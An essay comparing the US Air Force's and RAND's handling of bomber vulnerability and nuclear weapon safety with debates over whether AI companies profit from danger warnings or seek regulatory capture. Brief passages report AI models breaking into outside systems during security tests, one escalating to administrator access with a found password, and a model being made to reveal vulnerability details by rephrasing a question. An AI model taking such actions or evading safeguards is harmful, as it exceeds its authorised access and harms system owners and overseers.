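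### A weakness that cost money to fix

A finding that SAC was vulnerable could also help the Air Force ask for more money, since more radar, shelters and spare airfields would cost money, much of which would go through the Air Force. Fear for SAC's bases also made the missile gap more frightening.

The sums involved suggest that this was not the main motive. In 1956 RAND recommended about fifty measures, with a total cost of roughly 5% of planned spending on SAC and its defence. It wanted less than $60 million committed immediately, about a fifteenth of what Congress had just added to the Air Force's budget. The analysts took no position on whether the country needed more B-52s, and they rejected the idea that a bigger unprotected force would deter anyone. The Air Force was pressing for more bombers and did not want to hear that protection mattered more than numbers, even though protection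 also cost money.

Still, this was not purely a statement against interest, meaning a claim that hurts its maker if people believe it, because warning that the force was vulnerable also meant claiming that the Soviets were strong enough to threaten it. RAND's analysts answered the charge of alarmism by pointing out that they had generally assumed smaller Soviet forces than official intelligence did. But that summer's U-2 photographs showed that the intelligence figures were badly inflated, so RAND's lower figures could still have been too high. The weakness did not depend wholly on Soviet numbers, though, because one atomic bomb from an obsolete plane could destroy a great many parked jets.

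The team also pointed out the limits of its own advice. In February 1954, two months before R-266 appeared, Wohlstetter and Hoffman warned in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (1954) that the protections then planned or recommended for SAC would be useless against ballistic missiles that arrived with almost no warning.

### Accidents and locks

One of SAC's precautions against surprise attack created a new hazard. Around 1960 it began keeping some B-52s in the air day and night, armed with hydrogen bombs, so that no raid could catch them all on the ground. In January 1961 one of these planes broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two bombs fell. Parker Jones, a safety engineer at Sandia, the laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of American bombs, concluded in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. Two more bombers on airborne alert crashed,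 at Palomares in Spain in January 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in January 1968. Both times the conventional explosives in some of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium. SAC ended the flights after Thule.

The Defense Department's public list has 32 nuclear weapon accidents between 1950 and 1980, most of them involving Air Force planes. The journalist Eric Schlosser reports in *Command and Control* (2013) that Sandia found at least 1,200 weapons had been in significant accidents or incidents between 1950 and March 1968. Sandia's count includes many lesser mishaps in which a weapon did not come close to exploding.

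Engineers and SAC disagreed about coded locks, which keep a weapon from working until someone enters the right numbers. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered them for American nuclear weapons in Europe. SAC did not want them on its own weapons, because a lock meant to stop a rogue crew might also keep a loyal crew from using its weapon in the few minutes it had. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, later wrote that when the Minuteman missiles got locks, SAC set every code to zeros. The Air Force has denied this.

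In November 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice-president, urged the government to refit the older bombs that aircraft carried with safer wiring, or retire them. According to Schlosser, the Air Force preferred to spend its money on new weapons. Short-range missiles with outdated safety features stayed on alert bombers until 1990. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan found that secrecy and loyalty within the command made it slow to learn from its near misses.

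SAC had a serious military reason for disliking the locks, and no American nuclear weapon has ever exploded by accident. The Air Force's reluctance to pay for refits is harder to excuse. It seems to have been complacent about the danger from its own weapons, since the money would have come out of its plans while much of the risk fell on people who lived under the flight paths.

### Could the bombers get through?

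The Air Force's estimates of Soviet air defences are a sharper test of whether it was complacent about its own weapons. Strong defences would have meant that SAC's bombers might fail, so a complacent service should have given low estimates. That prediction isn't certain, because strong defences could also justify a faster and costlier bomber. Wohlstetter and colleagues expected better Soviet defences to lead designers towards supersonic and low-flying aircraft.

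The agencies addressed the question in a National Intelligence Estimate, CIA's *Sino-Soviet Air Defense Capabilities Through Mid-1966* (1961). It lists the Air Force's intelligence chief among those who concurred on 11 July 1961, and he added no dissent. Only a month earlier, the Air Force had dissented sharply on Soviet missiles.

The judgments he agreed to were fairly reassuring for a bomber force. The Soviets would have "great difficulty" with a large attack that mixed weapons and tactics. Their defences weakened below about 3,000 feet and lost most of their effect below about 1,000 feet. But the agencies had raised their forecast for the SA-2, the main Soviet anti-aircraft missile. In March 1960 they had expected the Soviets to build 350 to 400 sites around cities and industrial areas, and they now expected about 500 by the middle of 1962. They also expected a new missile against low-flying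 planes to be in wide use within three or four years, which would begin to remove the weakness that helped the bombers most. However, they lowered their estimate of how high the newest Soviet fighters could fight, from 60,000 feet or more to between 50,000 and 55,000.

The Air Force wrote no footnotes to this estimate, so it did not argue that Soviet air defences were either stronger or weaker than stated. It may have seen no need to object to an estimate that its bombers could get through. The evidence also left less room for argument than it did on long-range missiles, because analysts had identified more than 150 SA-2 sites but hardly any long-range missile launchers. One estimate cannot settle which explanation is right, but this one does not support the charge that the Air Force understated Soviet air defences. The Air Force also did not exaggerate every Soviet strength.

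### Paying for criticism

RAND could criticise the Air Force partly because its founders had planned for independence. It began in 1946 inside Douglas Aircraft, which built planes for the military. According to *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962* (Hounshell, 1997), Douglas's managers feared by 1948 that housing the Air Force's advisers was hurting their chances of winning Air Force contracts. RAND became a separate non-profit with help from the Ford Foundation, but the Air Force still supplied most of its money until 1962.

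By then RAND and the Air Force depended on each other, which gave RAND a hold over its funder that few critics have. When Congress pressed the Air Force to cut back on consultants, its civilian head, Eugene Zuckert, tried to rein RAND in. RAND's president, Frank Collbohm, answered that the Air Force could either give RAND what it wanted or close it down at once. Zuckert's deputy gave way, writing that he did so "with a gun at our head".

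RAND also had an unusual say over its questions. In *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*, an interview with Schneider, RAND's chief executive Jason Matheny says that the sponsor now owns the question and RAND owns the results. He thinks RAND persuades a sponsor to accept a better question perhaps a third of the time. This influence mattered in the base study because an honest answer to the Air Force's original question, about where to put the bases, could have left out whether the bombers would survive on them. The same problem arises when AI companies choose which tests to report on their own models.

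The Air Force's tolerance for criticism had limits. In the late 1950s, a RAND team studied limited nuclear war when most planners considered only an all-out intercontinental exchange. The Air Staff delayed the results but eventually released them. In the 1980s, SAC repeatedly rebuffed RAND analysts who argued that accurate conventional weapons could replace nuclear ones against many targets. A former SAC commander later told Builder that he had been wrong to reject the idea. Builder adds that researchers with unwelcome ideas often had to get past doubtful colleagues and nervous managers at RAND before they could argue with the Air Force. Criticism that stopped inside RAND would have left little trace, and Hounshell warns that the famous base study was only a tiny part of RAND's work.

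Secrecy made criticism easier to accept. The Air Force could hear in private that a surprise attack might destroy SAC, while Congress and the public heard that it needed more planes. Readers outside government got a full version of the argument only in January 1959, when Wohlstetter published "The Delicate Balance of Terror" in *Foreign Affairs*. By that December the dispute had reached the Air Force's own supporters. In *Overseas Bases in Unlimited War*, published in Air & Space Forces Magazine, General Smith (1959) accepted that missiles were making overseas bases more vulnerable but denied that this made them less valuable. Wohlstetter replied in the same magazine, in *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*, that he had always thought the bases indispensable.

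The Air Force paid for early work on weapon safety. In 1958 Fred Iklé and colleagues at RAND studied the risk of an accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion and recommended precautions, including locks. The Air Force was more willing to fund such studies than to act on them. It accepted criticism most readily when the remedy protected SAC's bombers and left them under SAC's control. A coded lock would have reduced that control by making crews wait for someone else's permission.

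## Does talk of danger make AI companies more valuable?

The Air Force got its money from Congress, so it gained whenever enough senators feared the Soviet Union. An AI company depends on customers and investors, so talk of danger can make it more valuable only by changing what they will pay or by helping it avoid costs. Warnings might advertise the product, create demand for AI as a defence against AI, or draw attention away from the harm AI does today. Critics often combine these claims, but evidence for one does not support the others.

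### How a warning could pay

An AI that could overpower humanity would have to be extremely capable, so a warning about it can also serve as an advertisement. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026) rejects this charge in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* but states it well: if AI is smart enough to kill everyone, it must be smart enough to help run a customer's business. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026) calls the practice "criti-hype", meaning exaggerated self-criticism that shows off a technology's power.

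Jones had two Anthropic researchers in mind. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon quit the company after four months and accused AI developers of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI do what people intend, backed him. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, though he considered the risk from current models low. About seven weeks later Anthropic published its plans to sell shares to the public. By Alexander's account, Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares when he left, so he seems unlikely to have been promoting the company, although the timing looks convenient.

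A more robust version of the charge doesn't depend on executives being insincere. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus blames people who sincerely wanted to slow AI down. He argues that by announcing that AI would soon transform the world, they gave the companies "essentially free publicity", made them rich, and convinced the US government that it had to have the technology. Marcus also thinks the companies were selling a promise they had not kept. That part of his argument has weakened as AI has become more capable, but the rest still holds, because a warning can advertise a product whether or not it is true.

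Perceived danger could increase demand for AI. Mandeep Singh, who heads technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence, reasoned that if AI is this dangerous, companies and governments must buy it to defend themselves, so spending that used to be optional becomes compulsory. He was not accusing anyone when he made this argument in an interview for the news site Axios (Peck, 2026, *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*).

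That is the closest an AI company comes to the position of the Air Force, which cited Soviet bombers when it asked for American ones. But it works only for dangers that customers can buy protection against. A bank that fears hackers using AI can use AI to find the holes in its software first. Buying more AI would not protect the bank from a system that had escaped human control. By Singh's argument, companies therefore have a better reason to talk about cyberattacks than about extinction.

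The distraction charge is that talk of AI danger helps companies avoid scrutiny of other harms. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, regards talk of extinction as a diversion by people who are investing heavily in AI. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch would rather discuss misinformation, biased training data and lost privacy. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that companies use existential risk to look responsible while escaping pressure over the harm they already cause. Bode (2026) argues in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* that the press's obsession with doomsday hides the deadlier problem that American regulators no longer function. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, also dismissed the more futuristic predictions and said that current problems deserved full attention. Meta presumably saw some advantage in that message too, which suggests that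 companies can gain by directing attention either toward future dangers or away from them.

### What investors said

In the week of Coxon's resignation, Peck asked whether investors cared that AI might kill everyone. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, answered "No" and said the subject did not come up in meetings. Singh said investors were looking at revenue, given how fast the companies had grown, and that the danger was, if anything, a point in the companies' favour. He added that a company about to sell shares wants this much attention. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, worried more about ordinary failures, and gave the example of CrowdStrike, a security firm that lost a good part of its market value after releasing a faulty software update.

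Paul Kedrosky, an investor, disagreed, saying that investors were "all over the map". Some, he said, feared the talk of doom would backfire by prompting the White House to take a stake in the company, diluting existing shareholders. An investor with this fear accepts that the product is extremely powerful and wants to pay less for the shares for that reason. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's share prospectus lists nationalisation among its political risks, so Anthropic's lawyers evidently saw the possibility too.

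Four people's impressions are weak evidence, and not all of them support the charge. If Sarma is right that nobody raises the subject, warnings are unlikely to be increasing the companies' value. Singh explained why danger should increase spending on AI, but he did not name a customer who had bought more because of a warning. He also gave a simpler explanation for investors' enthusiasm, which is the revenue they expect from such fast-growing companies.

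### Separating warnings from revenue

Nobody seems to have measured how warnings affect a company's value separately from the effects of its technology and sales. One way would be to track a company's share price in the hours after a warning that came with no other news. This was impossible for Anthropic in September 2026 because its shares were not yet publicly traded. Warnings also tend to coincide with the release of more powerful models, so either could have caused a later rise in value. Another way would be to compare companies with similar products whose leaders talk differently about danger, but there are too few leading AI companies for a convincing comparison.

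Only rough comparisons are possible, and they give little support to the charge that talk of danger is advertising. Swoboda and colleagues note that funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, while talk of extinction also increased, but they find no evidence that the talk caused the funding. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, came out in November 2022, and its success would explain both the increased investment in AI and the increased worry about it.

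Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large AI models, and its market value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT's release. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told *The New Yorker* in 2023 that he had never worried about AI and compared it to a microwave oven. Nvidia might have profited from the publicity of companies that buy its chips and warn about AI, but Huang evidently saw no need to give such warnings himself.

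Like Huang, most other heads of large technology companies have played down the danger. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was more hysterical than valid. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped in 2018, and in 2023 Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AI with human-level general abilities. If talk of extinction reliably made AI businesses more valuable, these men had as much reason as anyone to join in. The executives who did mostly ran specialised AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. One explanation is that such companies attracted founders who were already worried. A more cynical one is that young companies, unlike Microsoft, need to look important.

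Some people who call AI safety warnings manipulative also gain from saying so. Johnston (2026) reports in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups who want AI left unregulated have promoted the idea that the warnings are a "psyop", or psychological manipulation, perhaps on behalf of big technology companies. Johnston concedes that well-funded groups are also working hard to publicise the risks.

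### Withholding a model

The most obvious test of the advertising charge came in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, from general release and let only selected organisations use it. The company presented this as a precaution that would let defenders repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Critics called it marketing, because a company that says its product is too dangerous to sell is also telling customers how good it is.

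Either motive could have produced the decision, and Anthropic could have had both. The restriction cost it sales to everyone it turned away, but it also brought publicity and gave the chosen organisations something their rivals could not buy. The claim about the model's abilities is easier to judge than the motive, and later events suggest it had some basis. In October Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. One of them used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collect more passwords and change the system's settings (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

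By June the same kind of danger was costing Anthropic money. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both offline. According to *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026), media reports traced the order to Amazon researchers who had got Fable to reveal information about software vulnerabilities just by rephrasing a question, and had taken the result to the White House. Anthropic now argued that the danger was small, because the vulnerabilities were minor and rival models could find them without any trick. Dozens of security executives supported the company in a letter that described the ability as normal for any model that can write secure code.

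In April Anthropic was describing a whole model, and in June a single way around a model's safeguards, so its statements were consistent and may both have been right. But it stressed the danger when it controlled who got the model and played the danger down when the government did, which suited its business both times. Amazon's motives are also unclear. It had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic, but it also sells competing models, so its researchers could have been sincerely alarmed or its managers could have been happy to see a rival set back.

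### What the warnings cost

Warnings also create opposition to AI companies, whatever their effect on sales. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in September 2026 that the companies had been panicking over public hostility even before the Anthropic researchers spoke. They most feared that both parties would rush to slow or stop AI before the election. Coxon's warning drew 142 million views on X within about a day and a half. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, accused the companies of racing to build "a death machine". Ted Cruz, a Republican who had been one of the most vocal advocates of beating China in AI, called the risks frightening and said guardrails were needed. Bernie Sanders, who had already proposed a halt to new data centres and a ban on superintelligence, arranged a briefing for senators.

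Anthropic described some of these drawbacks to investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must file before it first sells shares to the American public. It warned that its positions on AI safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Officials might investigate it, apply rules to it selectively, or treat it worse in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. Anthropic also told investors that the export controls could return, that the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry, and that it expected to keep speaking out anyway.

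Some of this trouble could have happened to a company that never mentioned human extinction. Anthropic's longest fight with the government began when it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and another company could have lost the same contracts for the same refusal. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September.

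Warnings may also matter in court, because someone who sues an AI company over an injury can cite its own statements as evidence that it knew about the danger. Anthropic told investors that after a catastrophe the whole insurance industry might not have enough money to cover the damage, so the company and its shareholders could have to bear much of the loss.

Anthropic's prospectus devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, compares this with 38 pages out of more than 250 for Anthropic's rival SpaceX. By Mills's count, the risk section runs to about 69,800 words, while Meta's equivalent had 15,600. The length may reflect candour, legal caution or both, since disclosing a risk makes it harder for disappointed shareholders to sue.

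Anthropic's wording of the warning is more revealing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes a sentence on extinction from the prospectus that gives no such number. The sentence begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", and then lists the precautions without which advanced AI could be catastrophic. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who is himself worried about extinction, complains in his close reading, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the company plays the danger down and tries to sound as normal as it can.

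Anthropic's prospectus left out the odds of extinction. Since a prospectus exists to sell shares, executives who believed that fear of extinction sold them would have had reason to use it there, although securities lawyers tone down most things. The founders' letter in the same document did advertise AI's power by linking it with danger, but in a mild form. It said that to build AI is "to harness cognition itself", and that anything so powerful can do harm as well as good.

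### Do people stop worrying about present harms?

The distraction charge is easier to test, because researchers can show people warnings and measure what else they worry about. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments of this kind, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

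In the first and third experiments, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the second and third, they rated how likely each harm was within ten years and how serious it would be. The headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third.

The table gives the effect of the same headlines on ratings of AI's *immediate* harms, such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. A minus sign means people worried less about these harms after reading about extinction, as expected if the distraction charge is true. The figure in brackets is the probability of a result at least that strong if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted this probability to account for the 69 hypotheses they had registered in advance, because with so many tests a few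 will look significant by chance.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1–5 scale | +0.18 (below 0.01) | not asked | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Capability, 1–10 scale | not asked | not asked | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood, 1–10 scale | not asked | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Seriousness, 1–10 scale | not asked | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

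Only one of the seven results supports the charge of distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the seriousness of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level. This result deserves some weight, but ratings did not fall when the question was repeated in the larger third experiment. People in every group of that experiment also thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. The only clear effect was in the opposite direction. In the first experiment, reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of present harms too. A company that tried to distract the public this way might only make people more suspicious of AI in general.

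Still, reading five headlines once at home is far less exposure than years of news coverage. Thorstad and Bode's complaint is also mainly about institutions. Newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited time, so one issue can displace another even if individuals can worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effects on public agendas, research funding and regulators' attention.

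Swoboda and colleagues break the institutional version into premises. The first is that talk of existential risk attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves, allows companies to steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI instead of the AI in use. They doubt the claim about investment, for the reasons given above. The second premise is that if such talk has these effects, present harms get less attention.

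They agree that technology executives are prominent in policy debates but doubt that talk of extinction made them so. Tobacco and energy executives were just as prominent, and they usually played down risks. They also find little evidence that companies consistently steer discussion towards the future. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, its chief executive called them unacceptable and took the feature offline. The same year, whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting safety risks to regulators. A company using fear of future AI to distract from present problems would have had less reason to stop employees from talking about the risks.

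Their main example on lawmaking is California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills in 2024 against deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. One of his arguments was that the bill overlooked risks from smaller, specialised models. Concern about other risks thus helped to defeat a bill on catastrophic risks, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the distraction charge were right.

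Swoboda and colleagues also reject the second premise as it stands, because attention to one risk does not always come at the expense of another. They allow for some trade-offs. Removing bias from training data, for instance, might do nothing to prevent extinction, so a regulator or research funder with a fixed budget would have to choose between the two. Their case relies on a handful of examples, mostly from 2024, and one of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. They show that the charge is unproven, but not that it is false.

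### Who believed it first

Alexander's main reply to all of these charges is that Amodei was discussing the risks of AI before he ran an AI company. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he did not work in technology, Amodei took part in a debate on the risk from superintelligence, of which a 62-page record survives. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an "arms race" in which developers would neglect safety, and that he hoped they could cooperate instead. Alexander adds that experts with no company ties are worried too, and that the most popular charge is a different one, that safety rules would shut out smaller competitors.

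This rules out the idea that Amodei invented the danger to sell Anthropic's products. It does little to rebut Marcus's version of the charge, that sincere people advertise AI without meaning to. It also doesn't show that Amodei talks about the danger equally often whether or not doing so benefits him. A person can believe something for thirteen years and, without lying, mention it mainly when it is useful. Testing for that requires tracking how much a leader stressed the danger as his interests changed.

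The clearest case is Sam Altman of OpenAI, who talked less about extinction as his company became more valuable. That is the opposite of what we would expect if the warnings were advertising. In February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In November 2023, when ChatGPT was already a huge success, he said he did not think people were going to go extinct. The only specific drawback of AI he named in his 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" was disruption to the labour market. A cynic could answer that the warning helped a new non-profit attract donors and researchers in 2015, but by 2023 could only attract the attention of regulators. Altman may also simply have changed his mind as he watched the technology develop.

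Amodei's record is harder to interpret. In October 2024, as Anthropic grew, he published a long essay on how much good AI could do, partly to shed his reputation as a pessimist. In September 2026, with the share sale approaching, he warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents that could take over the whole internet. The timing fits the charge that he warns when it is profitable. But Anthropic's models had also become far more capable in those two years, which would give a sincere person reason to sound more alarmed.

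If Page Hedley's recollection is correct, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, did not think that a plan to avert catastrophe would bring in investors. Amodei hired Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, in 2017 to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. According to a *New Yorker* article that Alexander quotes, Hedley proposed to the company's executives that AI developers form a coalition to avert a catastrophic race. Hedley recalled that Brockman could not see how this would help the company beat its competitors, and kept returning to how to raise more money. Hedley was on Amodei's side of that argument and was remembering it years later.

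## Would safety rules protect the leading AI companies, and have they asked for them?

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". On this theory, Anthropic frightens lawmakers into passing rules that only a large company can afford to follow. Sacks also held the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). He was replying to Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, who had called AI a "real and mysterious creature" (Nextgov, *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies*, 2025).

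A week later, Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed to SB 53, a California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols but exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. This argument is weak, because a company can want many start-ups to buy its models and very few to train competing ones.

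Sacks had interests of his own. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* reports that Craft Ventures, the firm he co-founded, had recently backed a start-up that sells AI tools to federal contractors, and that the start-up mentioned his White House job when it announced the funding. Gizmodo also found little evidence that Anthropic was behind the states' new laws.

Critics had already accused leading AI companies in 2023 of seeking rules that would protect them from competition. In May of that year, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked a Senate committee for a new agency to license the most capable models, which is what Stigler's theory predicts an established company would want. A month later, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in "Why AI Will Save the World" that some executives hoped for a cartel protected by the government. That October, Yann LeCun, then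 Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the AI research group Google Brain, said that large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt.

All three men stood to lose from strict rules. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups, Meta was giving its models away, and Ng ran a fund that creates AI companies. But Altman had asked for a licensing requirement, so their charge is worth testing despite their interest in making it.

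### Bootleggers and Baptists

Andreessen borrowed his argument from the economist Bruce Yandle, who published it in 1983 while he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer protection agency. In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Yandle recalls reviewing proposed regulations for the government in the 1970s. He expected companies to welcome his efforts to get rid of expensive rules, but some were afraid that he would succeed.

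The economist Bruce Yandle argued that costly rules often have two kinds of supporters. Baptists backed laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, backed the same laws because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists.

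In the bootleggers-and-Baptists model, the Baptists can be right about drink, and the same people can belong to both groups. A company could employ researchers who fear a catastrophe and lobbyists who see a chance to hurt a competitor. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, concluded after years of covering technology companies that Anthropic's leaders are sincere, but their sincerity does not rule out a commercial motive for the company's lobbying.

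The bootleggers profited from the Sunday laws because the laws shut the saloons and left their own trade alone. An AI company, however, usually has to obey a safety rule it supports, so it gains only if the rule costs its competitors more than it costs the company itself.

### What a fixed cost does

Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer $5 million a year (an invented figure) for tests, documents and lawyers. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion a year at that rate, so it would spend less than 0.01% of its revenue on the law's requirements. A start-up with $10 million in revenue would spend half of it. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* describes Amodei's proposals as this kind of rule, calling them barriers to entry that a ten-person company could not get over.

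Under SB 53's threshold, the start-up pays nothing and Anthropic still pays $5 million. The burden is heaviest, at 1% of revenue, for a company whose revenue has just passed $500 million. If the law has any effect on competition between Anthropic and start-ups, it slightly favours the start-ups.

In an August 2026 post on X, Amodei overstated the exemption a little by describing companies under the threshold as completely exempt. Under SB 53, a smaller company that trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations must still publish a basic report about the model and tell the state about serious incidents. But few companies with less than $500 million in revenue can pay for that much computing. One economist whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 thought the idea of regulatory barriers to entry did not apply to an industry in which a single training run costs a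 billion dollars.

However, a revenue threshold can't protect start-ups from every effect of a law. Many small companies adapt open models released by a larger company. Ng's concern was that if a law made Meta liable for what other people did with its models and Meta stopped releasing them, these companies would lose the models they build on, even if the law exempted them.

The delay a rule causes can also matter more than its paperwork. Sacks returned to the subject in August 2026, arguing that a "DMV for AI" (named after the American offices that license drivers) would leave models queuing for approval. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replied that food safety rules are probably easier for restaurant chains to follow than for family businesses, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants. But restaurants don't have to wait for a regulator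 to approve each new dish. An established AI company would go on selling its previous model while it waited, whereas a newcomer might have nothing to sell.

Europe's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), offers the best evidence of how digital rules affect companies of different sizes. It took effect in May 2018 and applies to small and large firms. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), tracked the outside companies that more than 27,000 websites used for advertising, traffic measurement and similar services. A week after the law took effect, the sites were using 15% fewer outside companies. They tended to drop smaller ones, so the market became 17% more concentrated. By the end of 2018, the sites were using as many outside companies as before the law.

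The law seems to have affected small app developers for longer. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), estimated that it drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and halved the number of new ones. Some of those apps may have depended on data collection the law was meant to stop, so losing them was not entirely harmful. Still, privacy rules appear to have hurt small firms more than large ones.

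This supports Sacks's argument about rules that apply to everyone. It also gives lawmakers a reason to include thresholds like the one in SB 53. The large American technology companies had lobbied to weaken the European law, so they were not seeking it for profit, even if they gained from it.

### What the companies did

If safety rules protected the leading AI companies, most of them should have supported such rules. Two California bills offer a way to test this. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm and be able to shut the models down, and it would have let the state sue those who did not. SB 53 passed in 2025 and mostly requires disclosure.

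The table also covers pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. The federal law may set national rules in their place or set none. The ten-year ban on state AI laws that the Senate considered in 2025 included no federal rules to replace them. "Unclear" means the company took no clear public position.

| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Pre-emption of state laws | Federal rules in 2026 |
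|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sought changes, then said benefits probably outweighed costs | Endorsed it | Opposed the ten-year ban, prefers a single federal standard | Proposed mandatory testing, power to block releases and limits on speed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Did not endorse it, but was "pleased" with the final law | Asked for it | Proposed a framework that includes pre-emption; Altman welcomed a slower pace |
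| Google | Opposed | Unclear | Asked for it | Hassabis proposed an industry-run regulator |
| Meta | Opposed | Called it a step in the right direction | Lobbied for the ten-year ban | Unclear |
| xAI | Elon Musk supported it | Unclear | Unclear | Musk welcomed a slower pace |

Three of the five companies opposed the stronger California bill and sought pre-emption. They were probably no friendlier to regulation in private, since Wei and colleagues note that many companies support AI rules publicly but are much less supportive privately. The Cato chapter's theory would predict this for an industry in which a few companies bear most of the cost of a rule.

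OpenAI came closest to Sacks's description in May 2023, when it asked for licensing rules and had a large lead over its competitors. The following month, *Time* reported that the company had lobbied European officials to lighten their AI law. By May 2025 OpenAI was no longer asking for licensing, and Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead.

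By June 2026 OpenAI had published its own framework for federal regulation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the framework described the pre-emption of state rules in far more detail than how to measure risks, where to set thresholds or who would assess the models. If Congress enacted the more detailed parts first, it would override state rules before the federal ones were working.

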